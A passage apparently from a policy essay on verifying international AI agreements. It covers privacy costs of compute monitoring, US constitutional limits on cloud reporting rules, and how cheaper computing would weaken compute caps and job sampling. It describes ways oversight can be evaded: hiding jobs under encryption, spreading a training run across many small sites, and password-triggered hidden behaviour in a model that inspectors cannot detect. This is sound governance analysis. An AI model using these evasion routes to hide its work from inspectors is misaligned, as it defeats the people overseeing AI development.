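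A government that can read every computation can also read its citizens' conversations with AI systems, and could later extend a rule against toxins to political opinions. Gloria Z counts sacrificing privacy among the worst possible failures of AI governance, and rejects the idea that safety requires a ban on private AI services. A ban would also mostly affect honest customers, because hostile ones can run small jobs at home.

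The case for a ban is weakest for protected hardware, because auditors can still examine the program. It is strongest for large jobs in which the customer hides both the program and the data, but a limit on the amount of computing already covers part of that risk.

### Constitutional objections in the United States

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. A year later President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal. Lu points out that the draft did not explain how to determine what a model could do. A dangerous model and a harmless one of the same size may use the same chips for the same number of hours, so a company might have had to examine the customer's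 data.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict private companies, but Lu argues that courts may treat a cloud company as the government's agent if the company has no purpose of its own for monitoring customers' data. Billing and maintenance give a company its own reasons to measure customers' usage, but not to open their files.

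Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu thinks the doctrine may cover usage records but not encrypted content, because customers who encrypt their data have taken steps to keep it private. Accepting the terms of service might count as consent to a search, depending on how specific and clear the terms are.

The First Amendment protects speech, and Lu counts computer code as a form of expression. On this view, a law that makes a company write a decryption tool forces it to speak. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the courts never settled the question. Lu expects that a duty to report routine figures would probably be upheld, while a duty to make subjective assessments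 might not.

These are predictions about American courts, whose rulings would not bind an international inspectorate. The Fourth Amendment argument may be weaker for foreign customers, whom the 2024 draft covered. The compelled speech argument rests on the company's own rights, so it does not depend on who the customer is.

Lu would let the government require objective figures such as processing power and training time, but opposes demands for content. The mathematical limits separate figures from content in nearly the same way, since a company can measure the figures without the customer's help but cannot work out the content. A court can still issue a warrant for a particular suspect's data, but if the suspect used FHE, the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over.

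### If computing becomes cheap and universal

As computing gets cheaper, people can afford to hide larger jobs, even though the factor by which encryption slows a job stays the same. At today's slowdown, a $1 million job costs about $3 billion under FHE. If computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper, the same job will cost $1,000 without encryption and about $3 million with it. If the price halves every two years, the encrypted job will cost $1 million in about 23 years, or sooner if FHE itself improves. This matters more for a fixed target, such as a recipe or a model as capable as today's, than for training the most advanced model of the day, because rivals who don't encrypt will have the same cheap chips.

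Limits on the amount of computing would also lose their effect. The 10^24 operations in Gloria Z's example take 100 chips almost four months. A chip 1,000 times faster could do them in 12 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* already warns that better algorithms make small amounts of computing more capable, and that developers can combine many small sites for one training run. It therefore questions whether a treaty could safely exempt data centres with a few hundred or a few thousand chips. A regime could keep lowering its limit, but it would then have to monitor more and more people who are doing nothing dangerous. A cloud company also cannot monitor people who own enough computing not to need its services.

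There would also be far more jobs to check. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten forbidden jobs, an inspector has to check about 26% of all jobs, whether there are a thousand jobs or a billion. Automatic checks would become cheaper along with the jobs, but human investigations would not. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking a billion jobs would produce ten million false alarms.

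Faster computers would not help the inspector find hidden triggers either, because ten more bits in G's password cancel a thousandfold gain in speed.

However, proofs would become more affordable. One recent prover for language models has an overhead of about 50 times, which is a burden on an expensive job, but few customers would mind paying five cents to prove a job that cost a tenth of a cent. Data centre operators could then reasonably require a proof for every job, although fewer people would need a data centre.

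Rules built into chips would still apply to people who compute at home. But this would require secure processors in phones, cars and household machines, where people have the most to lose from surveillance, and every chip maker in the world would have to take part. Older chips without secure processors would keep working for years.
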